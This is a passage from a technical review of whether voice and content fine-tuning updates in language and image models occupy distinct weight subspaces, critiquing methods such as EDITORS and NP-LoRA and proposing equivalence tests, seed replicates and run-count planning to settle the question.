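The full method beats plain fine-tuning by 7 to 18 points. But without the warm-up, projection does slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on all three collections, so removing content directions isn't enough to produce the gain. The experiments don't include a warm-up followed by a second round of training without projection. Plain fine-tuning ran for the same total number of epochs but in one stage, so the gain might come partly from restarting the training. Accuracy rose as k went from 4 to 16, though, which suggests that the projection contributes something.

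Wang and colleagues give no error bars for attribution because a trained model always gives the same answer to the same passage. They ignore the variation between training runs, which may be large. Plain fine-tuning of another model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 52.5% with ten news authors and 74.4% with 50, although choosing among ten should be easier. EDITORS scored 92.5% and 75.0% on the same sets. Its 40-point gain on the smaller set is probably due largely to one bad baseline run.

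The imitation experiments are more informative about voice and content because they score the two separately. The model writes each passage from an author's name and a one-sentence summary, such as "A group works together to survive after getting stranded." The style score is the share of passages that a classifier attributes to the intended author, averaged over six classifiers. Two language models rate how well each passage follows the summary, which gives a content preservation score from 0 to 100.

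Raising k from 4 to 16 increased content preservation from 54.68 to 69.50 but changed the style score only modestly. This is the best evidence in the study that voice and content can vary separately. The passages also shared fewer phrases with the training text.

Oddly, though, removing content directions made the model better at following a summary. If those directions encoded content in general, removing them should have made the summary harder to use. They may instead encode something narrower, such as the subjects of the training books. Or the projection may just make the training passages harder to memorise, in which case removing other directions might have the same effect.

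EDITORS also scored higher than StyleTunedLM, an existing method that fine-tunes directly on the authors' texts, with 55.08 against 44.34 for style and 68.16 against 59.63 for content preservation. Four of the six classifiers were trained with EDITORS, which could favour it. But its style advantage is probably real, because it also scored higher on two independent style embeddings, which matched 22.7% of its passages to the intended author against 7.8% for StyleTunedLM, and 19.5% against 11.1%.

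These imitation results come from training without the warm-up. Adding it cut content preservation to 39.23, brought back much of the copying, and left the style score at 54.10. So the warm-up, which attribution depends on, also teaches the model the authors' subject matter. Wang and colleagues accept this for attribution, where topical clues can help, but it makes attribution accuracy a poor measure of voice alone.

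### Were the removed directions about content?

Wang and colleagues don't report the angles between the content adapter and a style adapter trained without the projection, and they have no control that removes a random subspace. Without these, it is hard to know what V contains. Nadaf's style core can't resolve this, because it came from contrasting instructions rather than from adapters.

Because A tends to stay near its random initialization, many of the "content directions" may just be left over from that initialization. Keeping only the leading k directions should help. However, the implementation ranks directions by the singular values of A (after dropping any that B maps to zero), whereas the method's definition uses the singular values of ΔW.

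The two rankings can differ. Suppose A has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 10). Then ΔW has rows (2, 0) and (0, 10), so the update responds most strongly to the second input, but ranking by A alone puts the first input on top. The choice of ranking makes no difference when k equals the content adapter's rank, because the projection then removes every input direction that adapter responds to.

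Raising k changed both attribution accuracy and content preservation, which suggests that V isn't just random. Sixteen random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space hold only about 0.4% of an activation's squared length on average, and removing so little should hardly affect anything. A control that removes 16 random directions would test this argument, and a second control should remove random directions that hold the same share of the activations as V. If either control also raised content preservation by 15 points, the effect would have little to do with content.

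Wang and colleagues did check content. A language model wrote a factual question about each passage, and four base models answered with different adapters active. The content adapter always scored highest, and the style adapter scored a little below the warm-up adapter. Wang and colleagues take the content adapter's top score as confirmation that the singular value decomposition captures the main semantic signal. But the test used the complete content adapter, so it shows that the adapter learned facts without establishing that the model represents them in the adapter's input directions. A more direct test would be to remove V from the original model and see whether it loses content while its style stays the same.

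### Orthogonal weights did not explain the gain

Wang and colleagues compare EDITORS with two methods that act on the weights. The first trains an ordinary attribution adapter and then multiplies its update by (I − VVᵀ), with no further training. The second constrains the style adapter to satisfy ΔW·V = 0 throughout training. Both scored below EDITORS on all three collections. The projected adapter did much worse, especially on Blogs50, while the constrained one scored slightly higher than plain fine-tuning.

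They explain the first result by saying that a finished adapter has already mixed style with content, so projecting out the content directions also removes useful signals about the author. If so, the two adapters must overlap substantially on their input sides, because removing eight unrelated directions out of 4,096 would barely change an adapter. This is evidence of overlap, but not necessarily between style and content. If the two adapters began with the same random A, the projection would remove most of any adapter, whatever it had learned.

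The second comparison matters more for the question of distinctness. A layer in EDITORS computes (W + ΔW)(I − VVᵀ)x. Subtracting the original output, Wx, leaves a total change in the weights of

ΔW(I − VVᵀ) − WVVᵀ.

The first term is the style adapter, which can't respond to anything in V. Neither can the constrained adapter, so in both methods the trained part is exactly orthogonal to the content directions on the input side. This orthogonality therefore can't be the reason that EDITORS does better. EDITORS adds the second term, which prevents the frozen weights from responding to anything in V.

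The second term of the EDITORS update, −WVVᵀ, also complicates any claim about geometry, because it reads from the content directions to cancel them. The input side of the complete update therefore almost always contains all of V. Divided by the smaller dimension, the overlap with V is 0 for the trained part alone and 1 for the complete update. The algebra of the method fixes both values in advance, so neither is a finding about voice and content.

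### Identifying authors from neutral text

The method also depends on the restatements being neutral. To check this, Wang and colleagues ran their attribution models on the restated passages. The models still attributed 52.80% of the passages in CCAT50, 33.67% in Blogs50 and 27.17% in Gutenberg30 to the right author, compared with 80% to 84% of the original passages. Guessing would be right about 2% or 3% of the time.

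That doesn't mean half of a journalist's style survived, because a journalist who always covers the same few companies is easy to identify from the facts alone, and the method counts habitual subjects as content. The test can't separate these clues from leftover phrasing. If some phrasing did survive, the content adapter learned a little of each author's voice, and the projection then removed part of what the style adapter was supposed to learn. Restating several authors' accounts of the same event would help, because the facts would no longer identify the author.

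### Measured overlap between subject and style

"Content" in image generation means the depicted subject, so these studies provide little evidence about the claims in a model's output, but they include a measurement that EDITORS lacks. In *NP-LoRA*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared independently trained subject and style adapters for the image generator SDXL. Typically, about 98% of the subject update's squared norm lay in the style update's input subspace. For a rank-8 adapter with 1,280 inputs, the share expected by chance is 0.6%.

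Taken at face value, this figure means the two updates occupy nearly the same subspace. But the measurement includes no repeats with different seeds and no pairs of unrelated adapters, such as adapters for two different subjects. A shared random initialization would easily explain the figure.

Two other results fit that explanation. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *QR-LoRA* that ordinary adapters trained on different images had very similar A matrices and less similar B matrices, the usual sign of a shared start. When Chen and colleagues projected on the output side instead, where a shared start wouldn't make the adapters coincide, the interference between subject and style remained. This second result is only suggestive because it rests on a visual comparison of a few images.

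Chen and colleagues use the overlap to design a way of merging adapters. They keep the style update whole and shrink the part of the subject update that lies in the style subspace:

ΔW_merged = ΔW_s + ΔW_c(I − (μ/(1 + μ))V_sV_sᵀ).

Here ΔW_s is the style update, ΔW_c is the subject update, and the columns of V_s are the style update's input directions. At μ = 0 this is plain addition, and as μ grows it approaches a full projection. They tested it on 32 pairs, with ten images per pair, and used two image models, CLIP and DINO, to score similarity to the reference images.

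| μ | Share of the overlapping part removed | Subject (CLIP) | Style (CLIP) | Subject (DINO) | Style (DINO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The recommended setting, μ = 0.5, makes images match the style much better and the subject slightly worse. In a comparison of six methods, 20 participants chose the images made with this setting as the best 48.6% of the time, and no other method exceeded 12.1%.

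It's less clear that the geometry causes the improvement. If 98% of the subject update lies in the style subspace, removing a third of that part is nearly the same as scaling the whole subject adapter down by a third, and the result has a cosine of 0.998 with the original subject update. Chen and colleagues object to simple weighting because one coefficient can't treat the overlapping and separate parts differently. That is true, but at 98% overlap the separate part is very small. Their plain-addition baseline runs both adapters at full strength. The right comparison would run the subject adapter at 0.67, which might work just as well as their method.

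The last row of the table is also hard to explain. A full projection should leave only 2% of the subject update's squared norm, yet the DINO subject score falls only from 0.54 to 0.39. Perhaps the remaining 2% is unusually important, or perhaps most of the 0.39 comes from the prompt, since an image model prompted for a dog will generate something that resembles the reference dog. A score for the style adapter alone would show how much the subject adapter was still contributing.

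### Separation by design

Earlier methods for images separated subject and style without checking whether the adapters were already separate. *ZipLoRA* (2023) starts with two finished adapters and learns a coefficient for every column of each update. It penalises columns where both coefficients are large, which pushes the two updates to use different input coordinates. Zhang, Ding and colleagues' masks similarly separated output coordinates, but assigned them at random, whereas ZipLoRA learns its assignment. *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* (2024) trains one part of SDXL for the subject and another for the style.

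*CRAFT-LoRA* (Li, Cai and Zhang, 2026) separates subject and style in several ways. It first trains SDXL itself further on 100 pairs that cross ten subjects with ten styles. It then puts subject adapters in the lower and middle layers and style adapters in the higher layers. The subject adapter is active for steps 1 to 35 of image generation and the style adapter for steps 15 to 50, because an image's layout forms before its texture.

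That preparation learns one set of directions for subject and another for style, merges them with a QR factorisation, and projects the result out of the model's weights. Li and colleagues describe the two sets as disjoint subspaces, but a QR factorisation can't establish this because it returns perpendicular directions even when the original sets overlap heavily.

In their ablation, plain addition scored 0.65 for subject and 0.60 for style. Assigning the adapters to different layers, with markers in the prompt to activate each one, raised these scores to 0.69 and 0.65. Preparing the model raised them to 0.73 and 0.70, and the full system reached 0.79 and 0.80. Keeping the adapters in separate layers therefore accounted for a fairly small part of the improvement.

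The failures come from how the method defines style. Li and colleagues treat the broad shapes in an image as content and the fine detail as style. A style that consists of flat blocks of colour has little fine detail, so the method treats it as content. The method also fails on a cartoon character whose identity depends on how it is drawn, and some of the style ends up in the subject adapter. Opinions in text are similarly hard to classify as style or content.

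CharLoRA (2025) makes a similar division for text. It is part of a system that imitates the Chinese writer Lu Xun, with one component for his general linguistic style and others for particular tasks, such as answering questions about his ideas. Its designers chose this division too, so a convincing imitation wouldn't show that his voice and his ideas occupy distinct subspaces.

Yang and colleagues also make a geometric claim about their method, QR-LoRA, which takes a set of perpendicular input directions, Q, from the leading part of a pretrained matrix and freezes them. Each adapter learns only a matrix ΔR, and its update is ΔRᵀQᵀ. Across layers, the cosine between the ΔR of a subject adapter and that of a style adapter stayed below 0.2 and averaged about zero. Because the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, this is also the cosine between the complete updates, so the measurement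 avoids the usual problem with comparing factors.

Even so, the low cosine isn't evidence of distinct subspaces. Both adapters apply the same Q to their inputs, so if each uses all of Q's directions, their input subspaces are identical and have an overlap score of 1. A low cosine means at most that the adapters tend to do different things with the same inputs. The orthogonality of Q, which Yang and colleagues credit for the low cosine, doesn't separate two adapters that can both use every column. Two identical ΔR matrices would have a cosine of 1 with the same Q.

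They also contrast the low ΔR similarities with values above 0.75 for adapters that train Q and R directly. Those R matrices all start as the same piece of the pretrained model, so they would be similar even if training had changed them in unrelated ways. The fairer comparison is with the B matrices of ordinary adapters, which start at zero, as ΔR does.

Huang (2025), in *Expanding the Content-Style Frontier*, takes the opposite approach and connects the two adapters. With B for output directions and A for input directions, the merged update is

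B_cA_c + B_sA_s + B_sM₁A_c + B_cM₂A_s,

where c marks the subject adapter, s marks the style adapter, and M₁ and M₂ are small matrices that start at zero and learn during merging. The third term reads from the subject adapter's input directions and writes to the style adapter's output directions, and the fourth does the reverse. Pulici and colleagues warned that averaging A and B separately creates such pairings by accident. Here training chooses them.

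Huang varied the balance between subject and style, kept each method's best trade-offs, and measured their average distance from the best trade-offs achieved by any method. The distance was 0.0182 for a version that could only remix directions within each adapter, and 0.0006 for the version with only the cross terms, which has the same number of learned values. However, the cross-term version covered less of the range, and the test used only ten combinations of subject and style. Two adapters that already acted independently should gain little from being connected, so the result is weak evidence of some interaction between subject and style, although Huang didn't measure how much the original subspaces overlapped.

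## What pattern of results would show that voice and content updates are distinct?

Wang and colleagues built EDITORS on the intuition that style and content are "partially, but not fully, separated" in a model's activations. If that is right, we need to combine several tests to judge whether a voice update and a content update are distinct.

### Patterns and conclusions

In this table, a "low" overlap is no higher than the overlap between adapters for unrelated tasks and well below the overlap between seed replicates. A "high" overlap is clearly above the level for unrelated tasks.

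| Pattern | Weight overlap | Activation overlap | Two-by-two test | Interventions | What one may conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tests agree on separation | Low | Low | Neither adapter changes the other's score | Exchanging the voice subspace changes only the voice, and likewise for content | Distinct in subspace, activation and behaviour, for this model and these texts |
| Orthogonal weights with interference | Low | Low or high | The voice adapter lowers recall more than a control adapter does | Exchanging the voice subspace also changes the fact | Distinct in the weights but not in behaviour |
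| Overlapping weights without interference | High | Low or high | Neither adapter changes the other's score | Each exchange changes one thing | Independent in behaviour, with a shared subspace |
| Only the input sides separate | Low input, high output | High where the adapters write | Either result | Either result | Little evidence of separation, since seed replicates can look the same |
| Only the output sides separate | High input, low output | Low where the adapters write, perhaps higher later | Either result | Either result | They respond to similar text but write to different directions |
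| Separation in some layers only | Low in some layers, high in others | Varies by layer | Either result | Removing the updates from the shared layers may end any interference | Separation in the named layers, if it recurs in new adapters |
| Seed replicates barely overlap | Near chance for every pair | Either result | Either result | Either result | The weights are uninformative, so only the other columns count |
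| All tests agree on overlap | High | High | Each adapter harms the other's score | Each exchange changes both | Not distinct |

Removing whole adapters has no column, because separately trained adapters nearly always show a double dissociation.

A study of image models comes close to the first pattern, though not for voice and content. Watanabe and colleagues trained one adapter for the same task on each of seven separately pretrained models, then gave every model the sum of all seven adapters. Average accuracy was 90.06%, compared with 90.34% when each model had only its own adapter. When they left a model's own adapter out of the sum, the other six raised its accuracy by only 0.06 points over no adapter, so the near-zero cosines went with near-zero effects. They still warn that a low cosine alone doesn't establish functional independence. The result also comes from different pretrained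 models, where orthogonality is much easier to get than between two fine-tunes of one model.

The merging experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer to the second pattern. Their masks made two adapters' outputs exactly orthogonal, but viewers barely preferred the results.

Separation in only some layers is harder to interpret because the same amount of overlap may matter more in one kind of layer than in another. Liu and colleagues tested an orthogonality penalty on adapters in different parts of an image model. The penalty raised accuracy by up to 4.17 points with adapters in the attention layers, but slightly lowered it in the smaller models with adapters only in the feed-forward layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers carry less task-specific variation. This is only a hint that the two kinds of layer should be judged separately, because the penalty may not work by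 separating tasks.

If removing a voice direction leaves the naturalist's voice intact, the model may not have needed that direction, or it may hold the same information elsewhere. The interventions column therefore needs one more check, which is to train a new classifier on what remains. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example, h = (y, y), in which a classifier reads y from the first number. Setting that number to zero disables the classifier, but a new one can read y from the second. Jiang found the same effect in small models that tracked properties such as how deeply brackets nest. After Jiang removed the direction that a classifier used, a new classifier trained on what was left was as accurate as the old one in every case checked.

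Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear classifier could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3% when Jiang removed random subspaces of the same dimension. Some of these representations had looked unimportant in the single-direction test. For the naturalist, one should therefore train a fresh voice classifier on the edited activations before drawing any conclusion from the model's answers. If it still detects the voice, the intervention hasn't removed it. (A linear classifier can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly, so even a failure to detect the voice isn't proof that it has gone.)

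### Three invented cases

All the scores in these cases are invented. They are for rank-16 updates that write to 4,096 dimensions, so chance overlap is 0.0039.

| Pair compared | Case A | Case B | Case C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed replicates | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Same voice or same facts | 0.25 | Not measured | 0.25 |
| Unrelated tasks | 0.05 | Not measured | 0.05 |
| Voice and content | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

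In Case A, the voice and content updates overlap 13 times as much as random subspaces, but so do adapters for unrelated tasks such as translation and arithmetic. The measure can detect a shared voice or shared facts, because pairs that have either one score 0.25. Voice and content are therefore as separate as any unrelated pair, but no more so. This supports a claim that the subspaces are distinct, but not a claim that the model has a special arrangement for keeping voice apart from content.

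The 16 angles are still worth checking, because their squared cosines add up to 16 × 0.05 = 0.8, and a single pair of directions 27° apart could account for the entire score. If the unrelated adapters also use that direction, it is probably needed for most fine-tunes of this model.

In Case B, the same score of 0.05 is almost uninformative. The raw score makes voice and content look nearly separate, but placing it between chance and the seed ceiling gives an adjusted overlap of 0.82, which makes them look like nearly the same update. Neither interpretation is safe. If another pair of replicates had scored 0.08 instead of 0.06, the adjusted overlap would be 0.61. Someone who had skipped the replicates would have reported a clean separation.

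A ceiling this low doesn't mean that training failed. Kawamoto and colleagues use a simplified model of training to explain why runs on the same model and task should be somewhat similar. The runs all start with the same gradient, so each moves partly in the same downhill direction, and the cosine between two runs is positive when averaged over random starts. But the argument gives no minimum for that average, and individual pairs can still have a negative cosine. In case B, one can switch to a measure with a higher ceiling or rely on behaviour.

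In Case C, the voice and content updates share a subspace but are functionally separable. They overlap almost as much as two adapters with the same voice, and their squared cosines add up to 3.5, the equivalent of three and a half fully shared directions. Replacing the naturalist adapter with a chatty one still changes the voice without changing the date, which stays at 1871. When fact set B replaces set A, only the date changes.

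The adapters could share directions without interfering if they write to them at different tokens. The content adapter might act mainly where the date begins, and the voice adapter on the words around it. Alternatively, the shared directions might hold something both adapters had to learn, such as how to lay out an answer. Projecting those directions out of both updates and repeating the swaps would help distinguish these explanations. If voice and recall both remain, neither depended on the shared directions, whereas if both fail, the adapters were using the same directions without interfering. Repeating the swaps at larger scales would also be useful, since two adapters that share directions may work together at normal strength but interfere when one of them is stronger.

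### Showing that an effect is absent

Claiming that voice and content updates are distinct largely means claiming that there is no extra overlap or no loss of recall. A nonsignificant result can't establish this, because a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that researchers often treat nonsignificant results as evidence of no effect, and recommends testing for equivalence instead.

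An equivalence test begins with a margin δ, the smallest effect that would matter. It uses two one-sided tests to try to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is at least δ in size, in either direction. At the 5% level, the tests reject this hypothesis if the effect's 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, stresses that researchers should choose and justify the margin before they see the data. It also explains that the interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail.

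Suppose the smallest change in recall that would matter is five percentage points. A researcher trains six pairs of naturalist and Port Ennis adapters from new random starts and measures how much recall changes in each pair when the voice adapter is switched on. The mean change is −1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The 90% interval runs from −3.6 to 0.6, which is within five points of zero, so the voice adapter has no effect on recall that matters. With only two pairs and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from −12.7 to 9.7, which is compatible with both no effect and a large loss of recall. An interval from −14 to −8 would show harmful interference, because it lies entirely below −5.

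Overlap scores need a different margin because the natural baseline is the overlap between unrelated tasks, not zero. One option is a tenth of the distance between that baseline and the seed ceiling. In case A that is 0.035, so "as separate as any unrelated pair" would mean that the overlap between voice and content updates is within 0.035 of the overlap between unrelated tasks. The choice of a tenth is arbitrary, but it is explicit, so readers can dispute it. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses a better-grounded margin. It compares two kinds of classifier in ten models and sets the margin at 0.03, twice the tolerance it had already found for differences among the top three layers.

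A threshold set in advance can still be lenient. Nadaf decided beforehand to call the persona core distinct from style if their overlap was below 0.30 and persona overlapped with itself at least twice as much as with style. Both conditions held, but 0.30 is about 190 times chance overlap, so two subspaces could share a good deal and still count as distinct.

Some studies instead report the smallest equivalence margin their data would have satisfied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and treats the result as a bound on the size of the effect, not as a finding of equivalence. One of its bounds is ±0.427, which it describes as too wide to count as a null result.

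### How many training runs?

Two or three runs are rarely enough to show equivalence. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive the number of runs needed in each of two groups. For an 80% chance of success when the groups are truly equal, it is roughly

n ≥ 17 s² / δ²,

where s is the standard deviation between runs. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of runs.

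They apply this to an earlier comparison of two training methods for an image model, with two runs of each. The margin was 0.01 on a score from 0 to 1, and s was about 0.008. Even if the methods had been identical, the test would have shown equivalence only about 3% of the time. The comparison needed 12 runs of each method, or about 42 if the true difference was the observed 0.0056.

For case A, if overlap scores vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.03, a margin of 0.035 requires 13 voice–content pairs and 13 unrelated pairs, or 14 of each with a small-sample correction. If each adapter is used in only one pair, the corrected number requires 56 adapters. Needing that many is a good reason to choose the margin before training any.

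Nobody knows s at the start, so Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot of four to six runs per group, which are then excluded from the final test. A pilot can easily underestimate s. When they tried the procedure on 1,000 public image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, experiments planned from five-run pilots succeeded 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of s raised this to 78% to 80%, but required more runs.

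### What counts as one observation

For a claim about geometry, each pair of adapters is one observation. The 32 layers of a pair are not separate observations, because they all come from the same two training runs. Neither are prompts, when the question is whether two updates move activations in different directions. Testing one pair on a thousand prompts can measure that pair very precisely, but it does not show what would happen if someone trained the pair again. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) follows this rule in a different setting, counting each training run from one seed once and treating the run's saved checkpoints as repeated measurements.

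Treating overlapping samples as independent can make almost any result statistically significant. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) shows how p-values fall far below 0.05 when one treats 64 overlapping subsamples of the same data this way.

Choosing the wrong unit of analysis can also produce a false finding of no difference. One of Nadaf's experiments tested whether an edit reduced broad misalignment more than it reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf set an equivalence band of ±0.4 standard deviations in advance. Across 195 test items, the interval for the difference fell inside the band, running from −0.33 to 0.14. But the items came from only 75 different prompts. When Nadaf counted each prompt once, the interval extended beyond the band, so the result no longer supported the claim of equivalence.

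In behavioural tests, asking more questions about Port Ennis makes each run's recall score more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between runs. Once those differences cause most of the uncertainty, reducing it much further requires more training runs.

Pairs of adapters aren't independent if they share a member. With 20 adapters there are 190 pairs, and each shares an adapter with 36 others. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, studied the same problem for pairs of countries, where a change of leader in one country can affect its relations with all the others. In their simulations, standard errors that ignored the sharing were far too small, and their correction worked well with about 50 to 100 units. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) warns that such corrections still underestimate standard errors when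 there are few units. Most adapter experiments have few units, so it is safer to use each adapter in only one pair, or to shuffle the labels of whole adapters and recompute the result.

### Correcting for many layers

Whether a layer-by-layer result needs correction for multiple testing depends on the claim. The claim that voice and content updates are separate in every layer needs no correction, because it is supported only if every layer passes its own equivalence test at the 5% level. A noisy layer can fail this test even if the updates are separate there.

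Someone who looks through 32 layers and reports the one with the most or least overlap needs to correct for multiple comparisons. The Holm method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Under Nadaf's rule, tests belong in the same correction if the researcher could have picked the most favorable result from among them. A hypothesis about layer 20 that someone wrote down before training isn't part of that set.

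A small experiment can be unable to pass the Holm method. The smallest of 32 p-values has to be below 0.0016, but shuffling the voice labels of the nine crossed adapters can't give a p-value below about 0.03. The correction by Gröger and colleagues avoids this problem because it repeats the search for the highest layer after every shuffle and so needs only one test. They show that the expected maximum of unrelated scores can rise with the number of comparisons, M, at a rate of at most √log M. This growth is slow, but it is easily enough to make noise look like a shared layer.

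### Other voices, facts and models

We could learn a lot about the naturalist voice and the Port Ennis facts from fifty pairs of adapters, but not whether voice and content are distinct in general, because every pair has the same voice and the same facts. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they want a result to hold for people and images outside their experiment. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes methods that allow for new subjects and new conditions at the same time. Similarly, we can treat both voices and fact sets as samples, and resample both when computing an interval. Three voices are too few for this to work well. A naturalist, a chatty neighbour and a plain narrator may all be easy to separate from facts, while a sarcastic or dishonest voice may not be.

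Results from one model also need to be replicated in others, and it's not obvious what should stay the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks which properties of a mechanism could carry over between models, such as its function, its position or when it develops. Trott tested this on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia language models of four sizes, with nine seeds per size. The heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in all the models, but their positions were much less consistent.

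If voice and content updates are distinct, a voice update and a content update should overlap about as much as updates from unrelated tasks do, while two voice updates or two content updates should overlap much more. This ordering should recur across models, although the particular layers and directions will probably change. Finding the same ordering in several model families would be stronger evidence than finding the same "voice layer" in two checkpoints of one family.

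### What would refute the claim?

The claim that the subspaces are distinct fails if voice–content pairs overlap more than unrelated pairs and the whole confidence interval for the difference lies beyond the margin. The claim that the adapters behave independently fails if switching on the voice adapter changes recall and the whole interval for that change lies beyond the margin. If a size-matched control adapter lowers recall just as much, the voice and content adapters still aren't independent, but the effect isn't specific to voice. For either claim, an interval that includes the margin is inconclusive.

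The experiment must be able to produce these outcomes. Nadaf requires any main statistic to be able to take the value that a rival explanation predicts. An overlap of zero fails this requirement if the training method forced it to be zero, for example by building one adapter only from directions orthogonal to the other's. EDITORS has a similar problem because it removes the content directions from the style adapter's input, so the adapter can't respond to them whatever it learns.

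Some rival explanations survive even a positive result on every test:

- **The trainer chose different layers.** If the voice adapter is in the attention layers and the content adapter is in the feed-forward layers, they have no matrix in common and may interfere less for that reason alone. Training both adapters on the same matrices removes the difference. One could also train each kind in each location, to see whether the separation follows the data or the placement.
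- **The updates have unequal norms.** A weak voice adapter will do little damage to recall whatever its direction. Tang and colleagues report that an adapter's directions are mostly settled after 10% of training, while its norm goes on to grow several times larger. Two adapters could therefore keep the same angles through training and begin to interfere only near the end. The test should use equal norms, and should also compare adapters that succeed equally well at their own tasks.
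- **Content leaked into the voice data.** Leakage could be expected to make voice and content overlap, but it can also create a false separation. If the naturalist's training texts are all about beetles, the "voice" adapter may mostly have learned about beetles. Its low overlap with the Port Ennis adapter would then be a separation between two subjects. A second naturalist adapter, trained on texts about something else, should overlap strongly with the first if both learned the voice.

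Leakage in the other direction is more likely to hide a real separation. If the Port Ennis facts are all written in the naturalist's prose, both adapters learn the voice, which raises their overlap regardless of the facts.

### Which tests to run first

It makes sense to start with tests that take little compute and could disprove the claim. The counts of new runs below assume that one voice adapter and one content adapter are already trained, and are meant for a first look rather than a formal equivalence test.

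| Order | Test | New training runs | Effect on the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Two-by-two test, with separate voice and content scores | 0 | Large: can end a claim of independent behaviour |
| 2 | Weight overlap with seed replicates | 2 | Large: can end a claim about subspaces, or show that the weights are uninformative |
| 3 | Activation overlap on the crossed texts and on ordinary text | 0 | Moderate: can show that orthogonal adapters respond to the same passages |
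| 4 | Unrelated tasks, used as overlap baselines and as size-matched controls | 2 or more | Large: can show that an overlap or a loss of recall is not specific to voice |
| 5 | Another voice and another fact set, used for same-kind overlap and for swaps | 2 or more | Large: can show that the measure misses a shared voice, or that the adapters don't swap cleanly |
| 6 | Interventions on subspaces, with a refitted classifier and matched controls | 0, but many model runs | Moderate: mainly explains why the adapters do or don't interfere |
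| 7 | New voices, fact sets and models | Dozens | Very large: can overturn a result that holds only for the original pair |

The weight overlap can't distinguish case A from case B without the replicates, so there is little reason to compute it first, even though it takes only seconds. If the replicates barely overlap, one can skip the other weight comparisons and use the training compute for swaps.

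Researchers also disagree about how much weight to give geometry. Tang and colleagues argue that interference depends almost entirely on whether two subspaces overlap, especially along the directions the model is most sensitive to, but Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that overlapping directions are not the main cause of interference. The evidence on both sides is limited, so for now a bad result in the two-by-two test should outweigh a good overlap score.

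If Tang and colleagues are right that directions settle early in training, the seventh step could require less training. One could stop each new adapter after a tenth of its training, measure the overlaps, and finish only a random sample of pairs plus any that look unusual. The random sample is needed to check whether the early overlaps match the final ones. This shortcut doesn't work for behavioural tests, because an adapter that has barely learned the naturalist's voice has had little chance to interfere with anything.
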